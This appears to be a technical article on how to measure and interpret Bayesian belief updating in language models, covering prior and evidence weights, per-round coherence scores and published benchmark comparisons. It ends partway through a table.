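posterior log-odds = prior weight × prior log-odds + evidence weight × log-likelihood ratio

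A Bayesian gives the prior and the evidence a weight of 1 each. A prior weight below 1 is called base-rate neglect, and an evidence weight below 1 is Edwards's conservatism.

Suppose a model has a prior weight of 0.5 and an evidence weight of 1. It starts with log-odds of 2 and receives evidence with a log-likelihood ratio of 0.8. Its posterior log-odds are 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.8, so its observed update is −0.2. Evidence for the hypothesis has made the model less confident in it. This happened because the model halved its prior log-odds, even though it weighted the evidence correctly. In the BCC data, however, this row looks like a failure to understand the evidence.

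Subtracting the prior from both sides of the regression shows what happens in general:

observed update = (prior weight − 1) × prior log-odds + evidence weight × log-likelihood ratio

If the prior log-odds are unrelated to the evidence, the first term acts as noise in the observed update, which lowers the correlation but not the slope. With the same weights, if the prior log-odds have a variance of 4 and the likelihood ratios have a variance of 1, the slope is 1.00 but the BCC is only 0.71. If the priors tend to agree with the evidence, as they do when earlier evidence has already pointed to the truth, the slope falls too. When both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.4, the slope is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, although the evidence weight is still 1.

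*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds. The share of white squares was the prior probability that a randomly chosen square was white. The participants stated this probability, received a test result that was correct either 60% or 80% of the time, and stated the probability again.

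| Viewing time | Prior weight | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a second | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.88 | 0.24 |

Both weights were well below 1, and people who had seen the grid for longer relied more on their prior and less on the test. The evidence weight was also lower for the more accurate test. With the short viewing time, it was 0.33 for the 80% test and 0.63 for the 60% test, so a single slope fitted to both would describe neither well.

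For the 80% test and the short viewing time, the prior weight was 0.77. Together with the evidence weight, this implies that a participant who started at 90% and got a positive result would barely move, and if anything drop very slightly, because underweighting the prior cancels the response to the evidence. Bayes' rule requires a rise to 97%. Across the experiment, about 27% of updates went in the wrong direction.

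Chan and colleagues showed participants 100 squares for a quarter of a second, too briefly to count them, so the stated priors were noisy. Noise in a measured prior pulls the prior weight towards zero, which can look like base-rate neglect, just as noise in the expected update lowers the slope. To correct for this, they used the true share of white squares as an instrument for the stated prior. Someone testing a language model can do the same by stating a base rate in the prompt, or can measure the prior again with different wording.

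The tester also needs to vary the priors. If every case starts at even odds, the prior log-odds are always zero and the tester cannot estimate the prior weight. In the opponent example, the prompt could state that 20%, 50% or 80% of opponents are type 1, and the tester could combine each base rate with the same sequences of moves. A single case is not enough to estimate both the prior weight and the evidence weight. If a model starts at log-odds of −1, sees evidence worth +1 and ends at +0.5 instead of 0, it may have halved its prior or counted the evidence one and a half times.

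A model with only two weights, one for the prior and one for the evidence, may miss other biases. In *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026), people guessed the contents of an urn from sequences of draws. When the analysis allowed only for errors in weighing the prior and the evidence, participants as a group seemed to neglect the prior and overweight the evidence. When it also allowed for other biases, such as reading too much into a run of the same colour, the group still neglected the prior but no longer overweighted the evidence. A tester who gives a language model several pieces of evidence in sequence should therefore vary their order, so that the effect of streaks is not mistaken for overweighting of the evidence.

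Language-model researchers have started to use similar regressions. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) relates models' probabilities after the evidence to their earlier probabilities and to an evidence signal, all as log-ratios. The signal comes from a fixed procedure outside the model. A weight of 1 on such a signal is Bayesian only if the signal is proportional to the likelihoods, so a weight below 1 does not by itself show conservatism. The paper presents its pooled estimates as summaries, not as results from independent data points, and any regression on overlapping pairs should be read the same way.

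### How much prior language models keep

The largest measurement of prior weights in language models comes from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by Kawada and Kellis. It covers twelve models from four families and more than ten million trials. The main task, which nine of the models did, is arithmetic with a suggested answer. A model might have to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, while a calculator reports 137. The measurement has four steps:

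1. With no suggestion in the prompt, record the log-probability that the model gives to the answer 137 and to the correct answer, 127. The difference is the prior log-odds.
2. Add a message that proposes 137, either as a sentence from the user or as the output of a tool.
3. Measure the log-odds of 137 against 127 again.
4. Repeat this with other wrong answers to the same problem, and fit a line that predicts the posterior log-odds from the prior log-odds. Its slope is the prior weight.

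Suppose that before any suggestion, the log-odds relative to the correct answer are −1 for 137 and −5 for 138. A message proposing 137 raises the log-odds of 137 to 6, and the same message proposing 138 raises those of 138 to 4.4. The gap between the two wrong answers shrinks from 4 to 1.6, so the model's prior weight is 1.6/4 = 0.4. Comparing answers to the same problem removes the need to know how strong the message is as evidence, as long as it is equally strong whichever number it contains.

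The prior weights of the nine models were between 0.20 and 0.65, with standard errors below 0.02. All of them carried over less of their prior than Bayes' rule requires. In 51 further combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. They also depended on who made the suggestion:

| Source of the suggestion | Range of prior weights across nine models |
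|---|---|
| A sentence from the user | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| The output of a tool | 0.00 to 0.44 |

Every model gave its prior less weight when the number came from a tool than when it came from a user. Gemma-4-E4B was the most extreme: it weighted its prior at 0.60 for a user and 0.00 for a tool. When a tool reported the number, how plausible Gemma-4-E4B had found it beforehand made no difference to the result.

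The priors still had a clear effect on most models' choices. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers it had not produced.

The Bayesian value of 1 is correct only if the message is equally strong evidence whichever number it contains. Under Kawada and Kellis's formula for a rational reasoner, a report of 137 is weaker evidence than a report of 138 if the source often reports 137 by mistake when the answer is 127. In the example above, a prior weight of 0.4 would be exactly right if the source were eleven times as likely to report 137 by mistake as 138. A model that expects others to make the same slips as itself might reasonably give its prior a weight below 1. But people are more likely than calculators to make humanlike slips, so if this were the explanation, the weight should be lower for users than for tools. The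 study found the reverse in all nine models.

The study cannot estimate an evidence weight in Grether's sense, because the messages have no known likelihood ratio. The closest substitute is the weight each model gave its own judgement, which the researchers measured by asking it separately whether a proposed answer was right and converting its verdict to log-odds. Each extra unit of verdict log-odds moved the final log-odds by 0.23 to 0.57 when the suggestion came from a user. When it came from a tool, the range was 0.08 to 0.50, except in Llama-3.1-70B, where the effect was about zero. A reasoner with a well-calibrated and independent check would have a value of 1. However, four of the models could barely tell right answers from wrong ones in this check, so a low weight was justified for them.

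That explanation does not apply to the logic puzzles, which required finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is far easier than finding one. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to judge it, then adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle. A test that measures beliefs with one kind of question and updates with another could miss this inconsistency.

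### Which numbers to report

The tester should report results separately for each model and each likelihood model, with intervals from resampled trials. The following set is enough for a reader to tell the main failures apart:

- **The averages and standard deviations of the expected and observed updates, and the BCC.** These five numbers determine the update slope, the BCE and the concordance, so a reader can calculate any score the tester left out. The standard deviation of the expected updates also exposes a model that scores a low error by making few distinctions.
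- **The update slope and the concordance.** The slope should appear next to the BCC every time, because either alone can make a bad model look good.
- **The slope divided by BCC²**, or a corrected slope from repeated measurements if the tester has them. If the upper limit is 1 or more, the data do not show that the model under-updates.
- **Direction agreement**, with the number of rows left out because the expected update was zero.
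- **The prior weight and the evidence weight**, with the range of priors in the data. If the prior weight is far from 1, these two numbers describe the model better than any score based on the observed update.

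## Scoring one step at a time over a long exchange

A model may respond correctly to the first few pieces of evidence in a long exchange and badly to later ones. A single score for the whole exchange doesn't show this, so Sobotka and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient separately for each round of their games. The score fell as the games went on, and they concluded that belief updating deteriorates over long interactions. The fall is well supported, but it is less certain that the models got worse at updating, because a per-step score can also fall while the updating stays the same.

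### The per-step score

The tester reads the model's beliefs before the first round and again after every round. For round t, the two updates are

observed update = log-odds after round t − log-odds after round t − 1

expected update = log-likelihood ratio of the evidence in round t, given everything before it

The tester collects both updates for every hypothesis pair in every trial. The correlation between them is BCCₜ, and the same data give an update slope for each round. As before, the confidence intervals should come from resampling whole games.

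Suppose two models play ten rounds. The first updates perfectly for five rounds and makes random updates of the same typical size for the last five. The second makes half of each required update in every round, with enough noise to give a correlation of 0.50. If the tester pools the rounds, both models have a BCC of 0.50 and a slope of 0.50. If the tester scores each round separately, the first model has a BCC of 1.00 in the first five rounds and about 0 in the last five, while the second has a BCC of 0.50 in every round.

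Checking only the final answer can miss even more errors. If the opponent plays B twice, the log-odds for type 1 should rise from 0 to 0.67 and then to 1.33, a probability of 0.79. A model that jumps to 1.33 after the first B and doesn't update after the second ends with the right probability, even though both updates were wrong. For this reason, Samanta and colleagues scored beliefs at every turn in BayesBench.

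Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, instead measured the distance between the model's beliefs and the correct posterior after each new experiment. An early mistake can affect that distance for many rounds. A model that wrongly starts at 0.90 for type 1 and then makes every update correctly has a BCC of 1.00 in each round, but its beliefs remain too favourable to type 1 until the evidence outweighs the bad start. The per-step score measures each update from the model's own previous belief, so it doesn't count the same mistake again.

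### What the game study found

Sobotka and colleagues scored both the internal and verbal beliefs of three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

| Game | Belief scored | Trials | Internal BCC below half its initial value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two types the opponent is | 800 | round 10 |
| Poker with a 20-card deck | The opponent's card | 2,000 | turn 3 |
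| The Chameleon | Which of four players is the chameleon | 1,168 | turn 3 |

In the early rounds, the internal beliefs were much more coherent than the verbal ones. Both became less coherent over time, but coherence fell more for the internal beliefs. In the matrix games, the update slope for Llama's internal beliefs started at about 1 and later dropped below 1, meaning that Llama still updated in the right direction but by less than the evidence required. The individual data points lay close to the line of perfect updating at first, then spread out along a flatter line. Updates also shrank in the other games and models.

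With 800 games, the standard error of a correlation near 0.5 is about 0.03, so the fall in the matrix games is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording of the games doesn't explain it either. Sobotka and colleagues rewrote the matrix games as business decisions by a chief executive, and The Chameleon as four analysts sharing a confidential channel with a rival firm's spy. They didn't rewrite poker because it already describes a realistic situation. Coherence still declined across 1,000 of the rewritten matrix games and 1,168 of the rewritten Chameleon games.

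Three closed models were also tested on updating as well as accuracy: GPT-5 (released in August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026). The updating test used 500 matrix games and covered only verbal beliefs, because the companies do not give access to the models' hidden states. All three models showed the same decline in BCC and slope, though it was slower for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering.

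Filbry and colleagues found that the models they tested violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models calculated the correct posterior exactly and remained consistent over ten or more data points. Decay over ten rounds is therefore not inevitable for language models, though the two studies used different tasks and scores.

Sobotka and colleagues don't say whether they used a single probe for all rounds, and either choice could distort the results for internal beliefs. They list one layer and one set of training settings for each target, which suggests but doesn't establish that they used a single probe. If they used a separate probe for each round, the observed update would be the difference between two probes' outputs, so differences between the probes themselves would look like changes of belief. If they used one probe, it might fit the hidden states of some rounds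 better than others. Plotting the probe's calibration by round would help detect this.

The other weakness is that the poker and Chameleon games may include ones used to train the probes. The 800 matrix games match the size of the test set that Sobotka and colleagues kept out of probe training, but the 2,000 poker games and 1,168 Chameleon games match the size of the whole collections, 65% of which they used for training. If these are the same games, the probes were trained on most of the answers, and the internal scores in poker and The Chameleon are probably too high. Neither weakness can explain the decline in verbal beliefs, which involve no probe.

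### A constant prior weight below 1

The score can fall over successive rounds even if the model's prior weight stays the same, provided that weight is below 1. If the model starts at even odds, the low weight doesn't reduce the score in round one, because the prior favors neither hypothesis and there is nothing to discount. In later rounds the prior has moved away from even odds, so there is more to discount.

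Take the opponent who plays A with probability 0.28 if type 1 and 0.63 if type 2, with both types equally common. Suppose the model has a prior weight of 0.5 and an evidence weight of 1 throughout. If x is the expected update in the current round, then

observed update = x − 0.5 × log-odds before the round

In round one the log-odds start at 0, so the observed and expected updates are equal. If the first move is an A, the model enters round two at −0.81 and drops half of that, which adds 0.41 to its next update. Another A then moves it by −0.41 instead of −0.81, and a B moves it by +1.07 instead of +0.67. If the first move is a B, the next update is −1.14 after an A and +0.33 after a B. In round two, each expected update is therefore paired with two different observed updates, which lowers the correlation.

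The slope also falls, because the prior tends to point in the same direction as the next update. After one A, a second A is more likely, and the discounted prior makes the update after that second A too small.

| Round | BCC | Update slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The final values follow from three variances. The expected updates have a variance of 0.541 overall and an average variance of 0.474 once the type is fixed. After several rounds, the model gives up as much of its old belief as it gains from new evidence, so for each type the average observed update is zero. The covariance between observed and expected updates is then 0.474. For a prior weight w, the variance of the observed updates is 2 × 0.474/(1 + w), which is 0.632 for w = 0.5. So

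Update slope = 0.474/0.541 = 0.88

BCC = 0.474/√(0.541 × 0.632) = 0.81

For these two types, a constant prior weight can explain only part of the reported fall. Even a model with a prior weight of zero, which uses only the latest move, would have a BCC of 0.66. Changing the evidence weight would not lower this score, because it multiplies all the observed updates by the same number. Most of the fall also comes early. With a prior weight of 0.5, the score barely changes after round four.

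The effect is larger when the types differ more. In a related experiment, Sobotka and colleagues drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1. If they drew both types that way, a prior weight of 0.5 would lower the BCC to about 0.62 and the slope to about 0.51. Even a prior weight of zero would lower the BCC only to 0.50, which is not below half its initial value. A constant prior weight might therefore explain much of the decline in the matrix games, but not all of it.

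Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence that models discount earlier beliefs. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, they showed small open models a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fully explain the models' predictions, but a version that reduced the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor at each step fitted almost perfectly in some cases.

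Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found something similar with rolls of a loaded die and draws from a bell curve. They raised the previous belief to a power γ before each update. In log-odds, this is the same as a prior weight, because

ln(p₁^γ / p₂^γ) = γ × ln(p₁/p₂)

Zhang and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small open models. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for all of them, and the instruction-tuned versions discounted their priors more. Zhang and colleagues did not allow γ to exceed 1, so they could not have detected a model that gives its prior too much weight.

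In both studies the process changed halfway through. Someone who suspects a change is right to give recent evidence more weight, so the low γ is less clearly a mistake. In the matrix games, opponents keep the same type throughout, so discounting their early moves does depart from Bayes' rule.

A constant weight may also be too simple. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to recover individual past moves from Llama's hidden state in round 15. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. With a constant prior weight below 1, the first move should have the least influence. This result gives some reason to doubt that Llama forgets at a steady rate, although information can be easy to recover without having much influence.

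The tester can fit the two-weight regression separately for each round to distinguish a constant prior weight from real decay. If both weights stay the same while the BCC falls, the updating has not changed. If the evidence weight declines, the model responds less to evidence in later rounds. Noise in the prior readings distorts the estimated prior weight most in early rounds, when beliefs differ least between games, so a second prior reading is most useful in those rounds.

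Another check needs no likelihoods. A Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero, whatever its current belief. Someone at 0.50 on the opponent's type expects an A with probability 0.455, which would move them to 0.31, and a B with probability 0.545, which would move them to 0.66. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.50. A regression of changes in probability on prior probability should therefore have a slope of zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when a model gives its prior too little weight. A positive slope suggests that the model gives its prior too much weight.

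*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this regression to models searching for good candidates in a series of experiments, along with a statistic that compares how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. The models over-reacted to new data, mainly in the first step, and their later updates were closer to the Bayesian value of zero on both measures. This is only weak evidence against a general decay, because a model that stopped updating would also score zero on both measures, since neither its beliefs nor its uncertainty would change. The beliefs were also measured indirectly, by a second language model that estimated them from the first model's written reasoning.

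### Weaker evidence in later rounds

As with hard pairs, noise lowers the correlation more when the evidence is weak, so the score also falls if later rounds bring weaker evidence. Suppose a model makes the correct update on average, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope stays at 1, but the BCC falls from 1/√(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89 when the expected updates have a standard deviation of 1 to 0.25/√(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 0.25.

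This can't explain the decline in the matrix games, where the prompt fixes each type's probabilities. An A in round 10 therefore has the same log-likelihood ratio as an A in round 1, so apart from chance, the expected updates have the same spread in every round.

The other two games are different. In The Chameleon, each of the four players gives one clue. A chameleon who speaks first has to guess, but one who speaks later can imitate the earlier clues. In one published example, a chameleon who has heard "Factory" and "Steam" answers "Textiles", which fits the secret phrase "industrial revolution". Later clues may therefore reveal less about who the chameleon is. The decline by turn 3 fits this explanation better than one based on the length of the exchange, because the players have given only three words by then.

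In poker, the set of hands may also change from turn to turn. A hand ends once all but one player have folded, so later turns include only the hands that lasted that long. These may involve closer contests or more cautious players than the hands in turn 1.

The expected updates may also become less accurate in later turns of poker. After several large bets, many of the hands that counterfactual assignment gives the acting model are implausible given the earlier bets, and the model's answers for those hands may be unreliable. This noise in the expected updates would also lower the slope, so it could be a cause of a falling slope.

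For each round, the tester should report the standard deviation of the expected updates next to the BCC. If the standard deviation shrinks in later rounds, the tester can compare early and late evidence of the same strength, for instance by using only pairs with an expected update between 0.5 and 1. If games can end early, the comparison should use only games that reached the last round.

When the evidence is weak in every round, scoring several rounds together reduces the effect of noise, because the observed update still depends on only two readings while the expected updates add up. If the evidence is independent, the standard deviation of the expected update grows from 0.25 over one round to 0.56 over five, and the BCC in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.75. Comparing five-round blocks from the start and end of a game can then show whether the score really declines.

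### Beliefs near 0 or 1

As evidence accumulates, beliefs tend to approach certainty. In the opponent example, a Bayesian's log-odds for the true type increase by about 0.26 per round on average, reaching about 2.6 after ten rounds (a probability of 0.93) and 3.9 after fifteen (0.98). If the method used to read the model's beliefs has a practical ceiling on the probabilities it can report, later updates will look too small.

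Suppose a model updates perfectly but never gives an answer above 95%, which is 2.94 in log-odds. Its actual belief has reached 3.50 in favour of type 1. Observing B should raise this by 0.67, but the answer stays at 95%, so the observed update is zero. Observing A instead lowers the actual belief to 2.69, or 93.6%, so the observed update is about −0.25 instead of −0.81. If the observed updates are plotted against the correct ones, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.17, although the model's actual belief updated correctly both times.

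Other experiments also show signs of such extreme beliefs. In the second experiment by Vitali and Banaji, 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were at least 95%. Samanta and colleagues showed models 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The smaller models' predictions tended to stay too close to 50%. The larger models often predicted the next flip with a probability near 0 or 1, even where the Bayesian answer was far from either. If a model becomes nearly certain too early, later evidence for the same conclusion can raise its probability only slightly.

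Reasoning models may be especially prone to this if the tester reads their beliefs from the probabilities of their final answers, because they usually settle on one answer before giving it.

The simplest check is to compare early and late rounds in which the prior reading was between 20% and 80%. If the decline disappears, saturation is a likely cause. But games in which the model is still uncertain in late rounds are unusual. Either their evidence was mixed or the model had been responding weakly from the start. A better check uses deliberately mixed evidence. In the opponent example, nine As and eleven Bs almost cancel, leaving a Bayesian at log-odds of 0.02 after 20 rounds. The next A should then change both the log-odds and the probability by about as much as an A in round one.

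### Room to move and leaked answers

Testers sometimes measure responses to evidence without using likelihoods, by recording how far the model moves towards the truth. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, show why this is unreliable. They gave seven models 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold whose outcomes were already known. Each question came with four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing. They recorded the probability the models gave to the true answer at each level and fitted a line. They call the gain per level the "update slope", but this differs from the slope of observed against expected updates.

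If a₀ to a₃ are the four probabilities, the gain per level is

(−1.5a₀ − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 1.5a₃)/5

If the probability never falls from one level to the next, the measured gain per level is largest when the model stays at a₀ for the first two levels and jumps to 1 for the last two, which gives a maximum of 0.4 × (1 − a₀). A model that starts at 0.50 can gain at most 0.20 per level, and one that starts at 0.90 at most 0.04, however well it updates. Jenkins and Cardei therefore recommend taking the starting belief into account, for example by dividing the measured gain by its maximum.

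The same limit applies to each round of a long exchange. Even if a model updated perfectly, its changes in probability would shrink from round to round as its beliefs approached the truth. Measuring the changes in log-odds avoids this problem, but only if the readings do not saturate.

Jenkins and Cardei also found that the evidence can leak the answer. A language model wrote their briefings, in one version after being given the outcome and told not to state it, and in the other without being given the outcome. The average probability assigned to the true answer started at about 0.52 in both versions. It rose to 0.69 when the writer had been given the outcome but only to 0.57 when it had not, so about 72% of the apparent effect disappeared. An audit had found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of the material written with the outcome.

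The informed writer may have selected or strengthened evidence that pointed to the right answer. Or the uninformed writer may have produced unusually weak evidence, because the decisive facts emerged only near the end. Jenkins and Cardei could not separate these explanations, and they tested the difference on only one set of questions. Either way, how strongly the model responded depended heavily on how the evidence was written.

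In a per-step test, a writer who knows the answer may make the later evidence stronger, and the model's larger responses could then hide a real decline. The tester should keep the answer from the writer and measure the likelihood ratio of the text as written. The matrix games avoid this problem because each move comes from a random process with stated probabilities.

### One history with two endings

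A tester who controls the evidence can separate real decay from all three alternatives in one experiment. Take the same history of moves and end it once with an A and once with a B, in separate contexts. The model has the same prior in both cases, so the prior cancels from the difference between the two posteriors:

Evidence weight = (log-odds after A − log-odds after B) / (−0.81 − 0.67)

For a Bayesian, the result should be 1 however long the exchange is. Discounting the prior doesn't affect it, and the strength of the evidence is the same in every round. To avoid saturation, the histories should contain nearly balanced evidence, such as nine As and eleven Bs. The tester should vary the order of the As and Bs and check that the model's belief before the last move is not extreme, since a model that gives more weight to recent moves may be far from even odds after a balanced history.

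If the evidence weight is 1.0 with no earlier moves and 0.5 after 20 balanced ones, the model is responding half as much to the same evidence, which is real decay. If the weight stays near 1.0 while the ordinary BCC falls, something else is causing the decline. Individual results could also become more erratic while the average weight stays at 1.0. Repeating some readings with different wording shows how much of that variation is measurement noise.

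A decline in the evidence weight could result from the number of moves or from the length of the prompt. To find out which, the tester can pad the short histories with unrelated text to the length of the 20-move ones. If the weight falls there too, added length alone is enough to weaken the model's response to evidence.

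## Published results to compare a new score with

A tester needs published results to judge whether a new model's score is high or low. The most useful come from Imran and colleagues, who scored models of very different sizes on the same data. Other researchers used different designs, and some of their results seem to contradict those of Imran and colleagues, so a tester should compare a new score only with results from a similar design.

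### Ten models on the same data

Imran and colleagues tested pre-trained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The models came from five families, and the largest had 14.8 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The researchers tested every model on the same 6,460 data points from ten categories and took the likelihoods from the probabilities that the model itself assigned to text.

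The table shows two models from each family. The spread ratio is SD(y)/SD(x), which equals the slope divided by the BCC.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update slope | Spread ratio | Direction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 0.74 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.55 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 0.67 | 63.7% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.58 | 73.7% |
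| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.50 | 70.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.51 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.58 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.62 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.58 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.65 | 75.8% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.906. The p-value was below one in a million, but that somewhat overstates the certainty, because models from one family share much of their design and training data. Within each family, the BCC rose with model size, except between the two largest versions of GPT-2.

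The slope rises with model size much less regularly than the BCC does. Across the ten models in the table, the correlation with log size is 0.94 for the BCC but only 0.58 for the slope. The smaller Falcon 3 has the lowest slope, although it has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. The larger of the two GPT-2 models has a higher BCC than the other but a lower slope, because its observed updates vary less relative to the expected ones. The table therefore supports the claim that larger models are better at distinguishing strong from weak evidence, but it is weaker evidence that their updates are closer to the right size.

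In a line fitted to the ten models, the BCC rises by about 0.12 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The line predicts about 0.69 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The models typically lie about 0.03 from the line, so a new pre-trained model within that distance of its predicted score is unremarkable. The family also matters. The smaller Llama 3 has about a tenth as many parameters as the larger Pythia but scores nearly as high, so a tester should look for a reference model of similar age as well as similar size. Imran and colleagues advise caution in extending the trend beyond the sizes they tested.

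Direction agreement adds little information beyond the BCC in these data. If both updates were normally distributed around zero, the share of updates in the right direction would be 1/2 + arcsin(BCC)/π. This formula gives 77% for the largest Qwen 2.5 and 66% for the smallest GPT-2, close to the reported 75.8% and 64.4%.

Imran and colleagues also compared the BCC with scores on six common benchmarks. The correlations were significant for BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and the hardest problems in the MATH collection. They were positive but not significant for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so these correlations may mostly reflect model size again.

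The evidence on training is weaker. Imran and colleagues scored four Pythia models at several points during training, and the BCC tended to rise, but not significantly. They also recommend scoring untrained models with random parameters but report no such scores, so it is unclear how far above zero a model could score without having learned anything.

### A check that found no gain

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events such as elections. Their Bayes check used 51 sets of four questions, which asked for the probabilities of two events, A and B, and of each event given the other. In one example, A is a Republican victory in the 2024 US presidential election and B is a Republican win in the popular vote. The models reasoned in writing before each answer, and the researchers took the median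 of several answers. They then calculated

violation = √|P(A | B) × P(B) − P(B | A) × P(A)|

Both products should equal the probability that A and B both happen. Fluri and colleagues call a violation above 0.2 strong, which means that the two products differ by more than 4 percentage points. They also checked whether a question and its negation received probabilities that added up to one, whether rewording a question changed the answer, and whether forecasts that can only move in one direction over time, such as sports records, did so. The table shows the share of strong violations, at a temperature of 0 unless stated:

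| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |
| Bayes' rule, temperature 0.5 | 64.7% | 74.5% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks, but not clearly more consistent on Bayes' rule. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 had 30 strong violations and GPT-3.5-turbo had 35, while at 0.5 GPT-4 had 38 and GPT-3.5-turbo had 33. GPT-4's average violation was only slightly smaller, at 0.25 compared with 0.28 for a temperature of 0, and 0.23 compared with 0.24 for 0.5.

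Imran and colleagues doubt that the reversal curse explains this result, because it should have made their own scaling results negative too. They suspect the error-based score instead. The formula does have the weakness they suspect, since a model that answered 50% to all four questions would have a violation of zero even if its answers were uninformative.

The formula also gives a smaller violation for the same relative error when the events are improbable. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but puts P(A | B) at 0.9 and P(B | A) at 0.8. The products are 0.45 and 0.40, and the violation is 0.22. If A and B each have a probability of 0.05 and the other answers stay the same, the products still differ by a factor of 9/8, but the violation is only 0.07.

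However, a model that always answered 50% would also pass the negation and rewording checks perfectly, and GPT-4 improved greatly on both. If the error-based score hid an improvement on Bayes' rule by penalising confident answers, it should have hidden some of the improvement on those checks too. A simpler explanation may be that 51 sets were too few. Each percentage for Bayes' rule has a standard error of about 7 points, so the check could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

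### Coin flips

Coin flips avoid the problem of estimating likelihoods from text. If every possible bias is equally plausible at first, a Bayesian who has seen h heads in n flips gives heads a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + n) on the next flip. After 25 heads in 100 flips, that is 26/102, or 25.5%.

Gupta and colleagues compared such answers with the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails". Before any flips, all the models favoured heads on average across 50 wordings of the question. Telling the pre-trained models the coin's bias hardly helped, because they generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, did somewhat better, especially when told that the coin always or never landed heads.

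Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models broadly followed Bayes' rule and that most of the error came from the models' poor starting beliefs.

Their estimates of how quickly the models discounted earlier flips give some reason to doubt this. At each new flip, the fitted formula multiplies the counts of earlier heads and tails by γ, which is 1 for a Bayesian who knows that the coin never changes.

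| Model | γ, pre-trained | γ, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |

After many flips, the discounted counts add up to about 1/(1 − γ), so another head moves the predicted probability of heads a fraction 1 − γ of the way to 100%. That fraction is 12% for the pre-trained Llama and 53% for the instruction-tuned one. A Bayesian who had seen 100 flips would move only 1% of the way.

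Some discounting of earlier flips was reasonable in this experiment, because the coin's bias changed halfway through. But if the models discount earlier flips in the same way when the bias stays fixed, their starting beliefs would have almost no influence after 100 flips and could not explain the remaining error.

Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did not clearly do better. For a coin that landed heads 20% of the time, the largest model's predictions were mostly further from the right answer than the smaller models' predictions.

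In BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. On coin flips, small models often updated their beliefs too little and large ones too much. Poor counting can't explain the errors, because the prompt always included the running totals of heads and tails.

The way the flips arrived also mattered, most of all for the small models. Samanta and colleagues either listed all the flips in one prompt or gave one per turn, with "Noted." as the model's reply after each. They examined the difference in Qwen 2.5 3B, where it was largest, by changing the number of flips per message:

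| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
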